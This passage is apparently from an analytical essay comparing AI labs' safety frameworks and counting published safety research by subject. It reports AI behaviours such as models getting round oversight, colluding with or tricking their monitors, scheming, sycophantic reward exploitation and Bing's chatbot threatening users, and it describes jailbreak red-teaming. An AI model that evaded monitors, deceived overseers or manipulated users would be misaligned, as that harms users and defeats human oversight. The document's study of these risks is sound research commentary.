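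| Left to other policies | Persuasion, bias and emotional well-being, among others | Risks outside the framework's domains |

Google defines stealth as a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as its ability to discover and use facts about the setting it is running in. Google sets a lower-tier threshold for this combination and promises periodic assessments once a model reaches it. These assessments also cover risky uses inside the company. OpenAI lists much the same concern, models that deceive or sabotage their overseers, as a subject for further research.

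Although nuclear weapons could clearly cause severe harm, OpenAI moved them to the research list, partly because so much of the necessary information is classified that outsiders cannot fully study the problem. For each subject on this list, the company promises to develop threat models, improve measurement and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The list is the closest thing to a research agenda in the framework, and every item on it is a frontier risk.

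Google has so far used its lower tier only for weapons and loss of human control, though the tier could have extended the framework to more ordinary harms. The tier has therefore lowered the level of harm that counts without adding a new subject. Google DeepMind (2025) had described the framework's aim as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Google leaves other harms to its wider responsibility practices, which it says cover more than severe risks.

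According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with required protections. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. METR listed the risks covered by version 2.2 of the policy as weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and cyber operations.

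In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with a substantially different one. Anthropic (2026) still described the policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, so hiring bias and ordinary emotional dependence fall outside its purpose. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and it provides for outside reviewers.

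The wider industry has converged on much the same subjects. METR compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The companies did not develop these policies independently. METR had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's five criteria and that its own reporting system parallels Anthropic's. Because the companies draw on one another's work, they may also omit the same risks.

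### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a useful test of these rules because it is both a present harm and a future risk. People already use chatbots to write propaganda, and a much more persuasive model might change beliefs on a scale no human campaign could match.

OpenAI included persuasion among the four tracked risks in the beta version of its framework but removed it in the April 2025 version. It said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of media.

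OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It may have failed on severity, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a change in public opinion, or on speed. But a manipulated election could be very difficult to reverse, which would favour including persuasion. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

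In the same document, OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. A lab can therefore study a harm that has no threshold. OpenAI gave up only the commitment to measure persuasion before each covered release and to hold back a model that scored too high.

Google did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had added "harmful manipulation" to its framework and developed new tests, some with human participants. Google sets the threshold at a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a great deal.

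Google, too, recognises that manipulation tends to work slowly and that society has some defences against it. It treats these as reasons not to require very expensive security for the model, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion makes slowness a reason against tracking the risk at all. The two companies define severe harm similarly but made opposite decisions about manipulation. No measurement had settled the question, so the difference must come from their judgement about manipulation or about what a framework is for.

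In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) published a study that shows the kind of research a threshold can lead to. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assigned each person to a comparison without AI, a model they had explicitly steered, or a model they had steered less directly. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on their views, and debriefed them. The design separates efficacy, how well a model's manipulation works, from propensity, how readily the model attempts it. A model that seldom manipulates anyone unprompted could still be dangerous if a propagandist used it.

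Google appears to have gone through the full sequence of naming a risk, setting a threshold, running a test and publishing the results. The threshold may not have prompted the research, since Google's researchers must already have known something about manipulation to write it. But the work shows that a lab can do controlled research on a harm that many people would consider a matter of politics or product policy.

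OpenAI has continued to develop its alternative, the Model Spec. In October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, and under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. A rule of conduct can cover a much wider range of behaviour than a capability threshold, including small everyday manipulations, but a lab can release a model that falls short of it.

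### Two frameworks that include discrimination

A safety framework can cover ordinary harms. METR compared twelve policies and found two that name discrimination. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also develops models, lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, separates malicious use, such as writing malware or sexually exploiting children, from harmful outputs. Harmful outputs are things that can go wrong when the user means no harm, such as an illegally discriminatory result or insecure code.

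Cohere's second category would cover the recruiter from the hiring example, who only wants a ranked list. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks deal mostly with malicious users or models that escape control, and neither case includes a well-meaning recruiter with a biased tool. Cohere's customers may explain part of the difference, because a business that uses a model to make decisions about people can face legal claims over the results.

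However, NVIDIA and Cohere are two of the three companies in METR's comparison whose policies have no capability thresholds. The other nine policies have thresholds, but none lists discrimination among its risks, so no company in the comparison had promised to add safeguards if discrimination reached a given level.

Discrimination does not fit a capability threshold well, because a model doesn't become able to discriminate at some point in training the way it might become able to find software flaws. A measured gap would be a better trigger. For example, a lab could agree not to sell a model for recruitment if changing the name on a CV changes the CV's score by more than a set amount. The paired-CV test could measure that gap before release. So the harm is measurable in OpenAI's sense of having a workable test, and its absence from the thresholds reflects choices about severity and novelty.

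### How law shapes the list

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The law now gives companies reasons, in turn, to test for risks they had left out.

OpenAI and manipulation are the clearest case. In May 2026, thirteen months after dropping persuasion, the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It covers four "systemic" risks:

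- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, including election interference and other coordinated campaigns to influence public opinion
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore restored manipulation to the list it keeps for legal purposes, but not to the one it wrote by its own criteria.

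OpenAI also brought manipulation back without most of the detail it gives the other three risks. It describes three tiers of capability for each of those, although it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it describes no tiers for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of the other risks but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation. It also suggests that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing the model beforehand.

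OpenAI has a fair point about monitoring, because an influence operation may consist of thousands of harmless-looking requests, and a test of the model alone would miss the pattern. Google's experiments instead measure whether a conversation with the model changes one person's mind, so a company could sensibly run such experiments and also monitor use.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's approach satisfies the EU code. The passage METR reproduces commits companies that sign to defining appropriate, measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier the model has not reached. An exploratory entry with no described levels seems to fall short of that, though regulators may accept it while the science is at an early stage. So far the code has led OpenAI to name the risk, but not to publish a threshold for it.

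California's law mainly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The duty to comply makes their published promises more dependable. It may also discourage them from adding promises the law does not require, since a company that chose to address discrimination in its framework could then fail to comply with that part too.

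The legal definition of a catastrophe is much broader than OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's summary, the legal definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that shut down a few hospitals might meet the legal definition but fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

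The words "single incident" matter as much as the numbers. Suppose a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations over a year, and all of them died. The total would exceed 50, but the deaths would not be a single incident in the usual sense. The same would be true of a hiring tool that caused $1 billion in lost wages one applicant at a time. Lawmakers often regulate such harms through consumer protection and employment law, but those laws do not require a lab to include the harms in its frontier safety framework. The lower death threshold therefore adds smaller disasters to the list, but not harms that accumulate.

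### What Anthropic recommends to outside researchers

A lab's research agenda describes what its researchers would like to know, rather than what its safety framework requires it to test. Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which tries to prevent catastrophes from future AI systems, has published a list of research directions for people outside the company. Anthropic presents the list as a "tasting menu" rather than a full programme. The team works on some of the topics itself and lacks the capacity for many others, so the list shows what the team values but is a poor guide to how its own staff spend their time.

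The team wants better ways to measure what models can do in the real world and whether they have hidden goals or would knowingly mislead people. It also recommends research on AI control, which means surrounding a model with safeguards strong enough that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. One method is to have an older, weaker and more trusted model check the work of a newer one, as when GPT-3.5 screens code written by GPT-4. But a capable model might trick its monitor, or cooperate with it if the monitor is a copy of the same model. Researchers could reduce this danger by paraphrasing the model's output before the monitor sees it.

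Another direction is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Anthropic compares the problem to a clever student whose teacher makes predictable mistakes in marking. The student can learn to write what the teacher will mark as correct, even when it is wrong. The team proposes an experiment to study this:

1. Start with a reliable measure of good answers, called R*.
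2. Introduce deliberate, systematic errors to produce a flawed measure, R.
3. Make sure the model understands the errors, for instance by describing some of them in its instructions.
4. Train the model to score well on R, with or without a proposed method of oversight.
5. Score the trained model on R*.

If the model does well on R and badly on R*, it has learned to exploit the errors in R. An oversight method that closes this gap might also help when nobody has access to R*, as the team expects will happen with systems that outperform human experts.

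Sycophancy fits this experiment well, with users' approval as the flawed measure. The team cites its own models' preference for pleasing responses as one tendency that researchers should be able to detect. This present-day problem is on the list because it offers evidence about how later models may behave. A researcher with that aim would measure whether the model exploits approval, and might never study how the flattery affected users.

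Elsewhere, the team is more dismissive of present problems. It says that current tests check whether models are pleasant, refuse harmful requests and avoid toxic text, and that these properties "suffice for assuring the safety of current AI chatbots". That claim is too strong, because a chatbot can have all three properties and still encourage a lonely user to depend on it or mark down applicants because of their names.

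The alignment list gives one team's recommendations, not Anthropic's whole agenda. The Anthropic Institute, with its Societal Impacts team, asks many questions about effects on users and institutions. The list can still influence people who will never work at Anthropic, because it shows which results a leading developer expects to find useful. A student choosing a thesis topic would find several suggestions in it for monitoring an untrusted model, such as training monitors on realistic synthetic examples of malicious behaviour or finding better ways to estimate the rate of very rare catastrophic failures. Anthropic had also issued an earlier call for work on capability evaluations, whose deadline had passed by the time the list appeared.

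## What labs publish: counts of company papers

A framework or agenda records what a lab intends to study, while a published paper is evidence that its researchers had the time and computing power to finish a piece of work, and permission to publish it. Several groups have counted these papers and sorted them by subject, and one concluded that companies "severely neglect" problems that appear after AI systems are released. The strength of that conclusion depends a good deal on how the group sorted the papers and which total it used to calculate each subject's share.

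### How Strauss and colleagues sorted 9,439 papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The team left out system cards, so the count excludes any bias test that a company reports only in one.

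AI papers often have dozens of authors at several institutions, so crediting each institution with a whole paper would count the same work several times. Strauss and colleagues instead gave each institution a share of the paper equal to its share of the authors, a method called fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. The method gives every author equal weight, so a student who ran all the experiments counts the same as an adviser who commented on a draft.

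Google accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or nearly two-thirds. Microsoft has 369, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have just over 60 each. Any average across all company papers therefore mostly reflects Google's research, and could stay almost the same even if Anthropic or OpenAI changed its research completely.

To find the safety papers, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "privacy", "bias" and "testing", which removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model then screened the rest for papers that were really about safety or reliability, and 1,178 passed. A model also sorted these into eight categories, again from the title and abstract. Counted by fractional authorship, the companies had 255 safety papers, about a sixth of their total, and the universities had 438, or 12% of theirs.

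### Company papers concentrate on alignment and testing

Most of the companies' safety research is on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues found that companies consistently gave low priority to policy and to risks after release, and published little on the safety of agents. Ethics and bias accounted for a much larger share of citations to the universities' research than to the companies'.

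Companies' choices about what to study matter more than the number of papers suggests, because other researchers cite company papers far more often than university papers. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, and university papers averaged 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues interpret the concentration as a preference for pre-deployment research, but their categories partly produce that result. The alignment category is called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", and each paper can have only one category. The definitions place sycophancy in the category for risks after release, but the model that classified the papers put several on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or elsewhere, including some that other researchers cite fairly often. The team noticed this and counted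 those papers separately. A study of flattery that already misleads users can therefore count as pre-deployment research because its authors proposed a change in training.

Testing is also a mixed category. The team had two language models look more closely at the testing papers. Only about 15–35% dealt substantively with problems after release, for instance through user studies or live monitoring, though the models left many papers unclassified. The split was about the same for companies and universities, so university researchers also do most of their testing in the laboratory.

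The count is fairly good evidence that company researchers mostly publish about models rather than about the people who use them. It is weaker evidence that they prefer future risks, since researchers can reduce a present harm by changing how they train a model.

### What the 4% figure measures

The best-known result comes from a separate search of the titles and abstracts of all the papers, including those outside the safety group. Strauss and colleagues chose eight high-risk areas, listed search terms for each, and found matches in 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%).

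| Area | Some of the search terms | Company papers | University papers | Matches that are safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, spam, phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 7 | 15 | 85% |
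| Behavioural | sycophancy, addictive, persuasive, reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial | advertising, marketing, hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 3 | 94% |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, probably because some papers match two lists. None of the behavioural papers covers addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

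Strauss and colleagues calculated the 4% as a share of all 1,527 company papers on generative AI, not of safety research alone. Most of those papers have nothing to do with safety. A paper on training image generators faster, for example, lowers the percentage, although its authors weren't choosing between present harms and future risks.

Dividing by the 255 safety papers instead gives 26%, which is too high because many of the matching papers are not safety papers. A paper on a model that summarises financial reports would match the finance list even if its authors never considered what could go wrong. A rough correction is to multiply each company count by the percentage in the last column of the table, which leaves about 32 safety papers in total, or 12% of the companies' safety research.

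| Calculation | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All matches as a share of all generative AI papers | 67 of 1,527 (4%) | 217 of 3,578 (6%) |
| All matches as a share of safety papers (too high) | 67 of 255 (26%) | 217 of 438 (50%) |
| Estimated safety matches as a share of safety papers | 32 of 255 (12%) | 82 of 438 (19%) |

The corrected figures are only estimates, because Strauss and colleagues give one safety percentage for each area, without separating companies from universities, and the calculation counts some papers twice. But companies come out below universities with every denominator used.

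Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between 4% and 6%. Without those two rows, the matches come to about 3.5% of company papers and 3.2% of university papers. Companies published on accuracy at about twice the universities' rate, and the two rates were close on behavioural risks. The medical gap may exist only because several of these universities have medical schools. The misinformation gap is harder to excuse, because the companies' products can produce misinformation and the companies hold the records of how people use those products.

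The search terms are also narrow. A paper about bad advice to "patients" would not match the medical list unless it also used a word like "hospital". The behavioural list includes "addictive" but not "emotional dependence" or "companionship", so the search could have missed research on attachment to chatbots. There is no list for bias, so the paired-CV study would match if its abstract used the word "hiring", but not if it only mentioned job applicants. Other terms are too broad. A paper on reward hacking, for example, may be entirely about future systems. To measure these errors, someone would have to read a random sample of the papers and compare their judgements with the search results.

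The period covered also lowers the figure. The data start almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people used a chatbot often enough to become dependent on one. They end a year before Google DeepMind published its experiments on manipulation.

People tend to leave out these limits when they repeat the number. The AI Disclosures Project, where the team works, wrote in its summary *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) that only 4% of generative AI papers address "real-world deployment impacts". A search for eight groups of words can't support such a broad claim. In a peer-reviewed version published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, Strauss and colleagues describe the same 1,178 papers as being about "AI risk and reliability".

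### Has research on bias declined?

Strauss and colleagues also say that companies' attention to bias has declined, and that only academics now give attention to ethics and bias research. The reported decline matters more for the distraction argument than the 4% figure does, because it would at least be consistent with one concern displacing another.

The evidence is a breakdown of papers and citations by category and year, but the counts are small. If the 255 papers were spread evenly over eight categories and just over five years, there would be about six per category per year, so a drop of three or four could look like a trend. The share of papers on bias could also fall even if their number didn't, because research on alignment and testing grew quickly. Citation counts are a poor guide to recent years because new papers have had less time to be cited.

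Some bias research may now be counted in another category. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. If company researchers now reduce bias by adjusting a model's general behavior, the sorting model could reasonably label their papers alignment. Strauss and colleagues object to treating bias this way because it can miss statistical disparities that appear in use, such as different error rates for different groups of patients. That is a fair objection to how companies study bias, but it doesn't show that they have stopped studying it.

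Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because it was holding work back for competitive reasons. Google supplies most of the company papers, so the published count could have fallen even while its research on bias continued.

In an abstract for the working paper, Strauss and colleagues attribute the decline to commercial pressure and concern about existential risk. The paper gives reasons for suspecting both, including that alignment research began among people worried about extinction. But counting papers can't show why a researcher chose a subject, or whether people and budgets moved from bias to alignment.

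*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of the vocabulary in OpenAI's publications from December 2015 to July 2025, doesn't show a decline either. "Ethics" or a related word appeared in 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). The web articles never used such words more than seven times in a year, whereas "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024. OpenAI clearly prefers the language of safety, but it used "ethics" so rarely that its use could hardly have declined.

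Word counts are also a poor measure of research topics. The web article that used "ethics" most was an announcement of a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber contained the word. A researcher could also measure gender bias without ever writing "ethics".

### Which future risks three labs chose to study

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave one of the companies as an affiliation. They put each paper in the single category that fitted best.

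| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Prevent bad behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
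| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather resources or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Get models to report accurately what they have learned | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find ways of building AI that offer stronger guarantees | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Deliberately build a faulty model in order to study the fault | 1 | 1% |
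| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Contain a model that may be working against its developer | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use, such as tests for stereotypes or hate speech and work on removing personal information from models. The shares of the 80 papers they counted therefore show which future-risk questions the labs chose to study, but not how much work the labs did on present harms.

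Even so, the largest category is closely tied to existing products. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Much of the work that Delaney and colleagues counted as addressing large-scale risks was therefore immediately useful to the labs.

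The study counted only one paper on model organisms, so one more would double the total. It counted none on multi-agent safety, although Google DeepMind has done relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate. The study missed some of these papers because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right search terms. An earlier version also omitted relevant papers because of faulty code, which Delaney and colleagues corrected.

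### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Because labs keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each line of work. They considered three incentives:

- **Reputation:** the research helps the company attract customers and staff, or avoid a scandal.
- **Regulation:** it helps the company comply with rules, though it may also encourage lawmakers to write new ones.
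- **Usefulness:** it makes the company's products better.

Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful and reduces the chance of an offensive answer that embarrasses the company or breaks a law. Robustness has similar advantages. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users under the name "Sydney", and a more robust system might have avoided that.

Companies have little incentive to study model organisms, which are models built to have a harmful trait such as deception. News that a company has deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and convincing evidence of deception could lead to stricter rules. If the company later causes an accident, a court may be more likely to find it negligent because it knew about the danger. The research also does little to improve products, since the models are usually simpler than the ones the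 company sells.

A lab wants safety evaluations that will satisfy regulators, but it also has a reason to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists fund evaluations even where labs already do many of their own.

Delaney and colleagues leave the labs' values out of their analysis. They note that concern about large-scale risk helped motivate the founding of all three labs, but they could not see how it would affect the choice between particular subjects. Anthropic's record suggests that values do matter. Its researchers pioneered model organisms despite the poor incentives, and Delaney and colleagues credit them with 12 papers on interpretability, a subject most customers never notice.

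These results make it harder to explain the labs' choices mainly by fear of extinction, as some critics do. If that fear had driven the research, the labs would probably have published more than three papers on power-seeking and at least one on control. They published far more in the categories with the most immediate product benefits. But control was a very new subject, which may partly explain the lack of papers on it. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that described itself as control research. The large share of interpretability papers also fits the extinction explanation fairly well, since a major aim of that research is to detect hidden goals.

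The same three incentives can apply to present harms, although Delaney and colleagues don't use them that way. Employment law and demand from business customers both give a lab reason to fix biased hiring advice, but a published measurement of the bias could help a rejected applicant sue. Labs have less incentive to reduce emotional dependence, because a user who depends on a chatbot keeps coming back to it.

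The count of published papers would therefore be the same whether a lab studied a present harm and kept the results private or did not study it at all. Strauss and colleagues recognise the first possibility. They argue that companies have reason to play down problems in their products, and partly for that reason they want outside researchers to have access to usage records. Because their count leaves out unpublished work, it cannot establish how much research the companies do.

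### Did the predicted gaps last?

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted that incentives would remain weak for research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and that labs would do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why control was not on the list of lasting gaps, since it had no papers and the analysis found few incentives for it. Delaney and colleagues had reasoned that control did not conflict with a company's interests, so labs would take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked.

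Anthropic later recommended control research to outsiders, which suggests that at least one lab had become interested in it. However, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, includes only 9 on control and 5 on model organisms out of 2,328 safety papers. It includes 45 on multi-agent safety and 27 on agent foundations, a theoretical subject that Delaney and colleagues put under safety by design.

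These totals are consistent with lasting gaps, but they don't test the forecast properly. They combine labs with universities and include five years of papers from before the forecast. Much safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts, which the conference count leaves out. The labels also differ, so the 34 papers on scheming and deception may include some that Delaney and colleagues would have called model organisms. A fair test would apply their original criteria to what the three labs have published since August 2024. Delaney and colleagues made their code and list of papers public, so someone could run this test.

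Labs' incentives to study multi-agent safety have probably changed. Delaney and colleagues thought labs might neglect it because nobody knows whom to blame when systems from several developers interact. But in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents that worked together were OpenAI's own. OpenAI was clearly responsible, so it now has a much stronger reason to study how groups of its agents behave, though it may not publish that research.

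### Counting what labs put on their websites

Lennart Finke took a simpler approach in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). He collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave only the titles to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then fitted a curve to show how the share of each company's research that was about safety had changed.

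The share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. The result surprised Finke, because many people in AI safety regard Anthropic as the lab that cares most about the subject. He was cautious about it because his 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and because a blog post at one company may represent far more work than a paper at another. He also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have started publishing more.

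Readers of Finke's version on LessWrong raised more serious problems. One pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment research, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that he would need to add it. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the share of its published work that is about safety. This reader also argued that public data can't answer the question at all, because labs publish very little of the research that makes their leading models more capable.

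A hypothetical lab has 80 capability projects and 20 safety projects, and it publishes 10 of the capability projects and 15 of the safety projects. Safety makes up 60% of its publications but only 20% of its projects. If the lab does the same research the next year but publishes 30 capability projects instead of 10, the safety share of its publications falls to 33%, and it would appear to an outsider to be turning away from safety.

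Finke's labels don't separate future risks from present harms either. A post about preventing chatbots from encouraging self-harm and one about preventing a future model from deceiving its developers could both count as safety, so his results show only the balance between safety and everything else.

The 2026 conference count covered 55,794 papers, far more than Finke collected, and also recorded who wrote the safety papers. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These figures include any paper with at least one author from the lab, but Google DeepMind led only 42 papers. Strauss and colleagues adjusted for authorship because a lab can appear on many papers written mostly by people elsewhere.

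Counts of whole conferences, including the 69,290 papers in *Whose Safety?*, describe the field better than they describe a company. The 2026 count classified ethics and fairness papers separately, but it searched for lab affiliations only among the safety papers. Extending that search to the ethics and fairness papers would show how each lab divides its conference papers between safety and ethics or fairness.

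## What conferences accept: safety and ethics papers compared

Lab researchers and university researchers submit papers to the same conferences, and the programmes show which research on AI's harms passes peer review. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society. The ethics conferences are small and supply only 2.5% of the papers. The papers come from every kind of institution, and the study does not separate the labs' papers from the rest.

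Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract, in two stages:

1. A cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. When in doubt, it chose ethics or safety. This left 8,374 papers in those two classes.
2. A second model, with longer instructions, judged whether ethics or safety was a main goal of each paper or only a side note. It dropped the side notes and recorded the subject, methods and evidence of the other papers.

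The final set contained 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. A paper counted as ethics if it studied harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It counted as safety if it studied how to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

### Safety grew, and ethics kept its share

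The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics stayed at roughly 5–7%, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, because the conferences were growing.

The ethics share held steady, whereas it should have fallen if safety research had been pushing ethics research out. This counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument, at least for conference papers. But a count of papers can't rule out that ethics research would have grown faster without competition from a popular field for students and funding.

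Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but by only 69, so slightly different rules for classifying borderline papers could reverse the order. The lead is much larger at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers that year.

### Twenty-eight papers on the best-known dangers

The subjects of the accepted papers don't fit the common criticism that safety researchers neglect present harms because they are preoccupied with catastrophe.

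| Main subject | Safety papers | Share | Abstracts that mention harm to people or social groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | 2% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | 22% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | 8% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | 5% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% | 26% |
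| Scheming, dangerous-capability tests, control and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% | Not given |
| All other subjects | 118 | 5.4% | Varies |

The row of 28 papers covers much of what safety frameworks and public warnings are about. Fourteen are on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk. A broader count could add scalable oversight, multi-agent safety, model organisms and agent foundations, since researchers in these areas often have future systems in mind. That would bring the total to 200 papers, or 9%.

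Some research on catastrophic risk is missing from these figures. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of dangerous capabilities might well appear. They also counted each paper under one main subject, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model could count only as interpretability.

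Still, the count of three machine-learning conferences up to 2026 also included few papers on control or scheming. Research on catastrophic risk is rare in conference programmes, but it may be much more common inside the labs, where staff run many of these tests for their own release decisions.

### What the common kinds of safety research are good for

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training together make up 72% of the safety papers. Whether this work serves present or future needs depends on the topic, and sometimes on the individual paper.

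Red-teaming has the most obvious present use. Researchers attack a model to find out what it can be made to do, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it (a jailbreak). Developers can then try to block the methods that worked. A trick that gets a phishing email out of today's chatbot might get weapon instructions out of a later one, so the work plausibly helps with both present harms and future risks.

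Silva and Oduro link the rise of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew much faster. Its own output rose slightly, from about six papers a year to about eight.

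Alignment training changes how a released model treats its users, so it can directly reduce present harms, but it can also cause them. Several papers in the collection found that alignment training, toxicity filters and "detoxification" (training a model to avoid offensive language) harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse, for instance, may block its speakers' harmless messages. The researchers who documented these effects described them as ethics problems, and the study classified their papers as ethics, so someone who read only the safety papers could easily miss these side effects of safety methods.

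Interpretability is the hardest of the three to classify. Under the study's rules, any general insight into how models represent information or reason counts as safety, even if it comes from a toy model. A paper on how a tiny network adds two numbers would therefore count, whether the researchers hoped to detect hidden goals in future systems or were simply curious.

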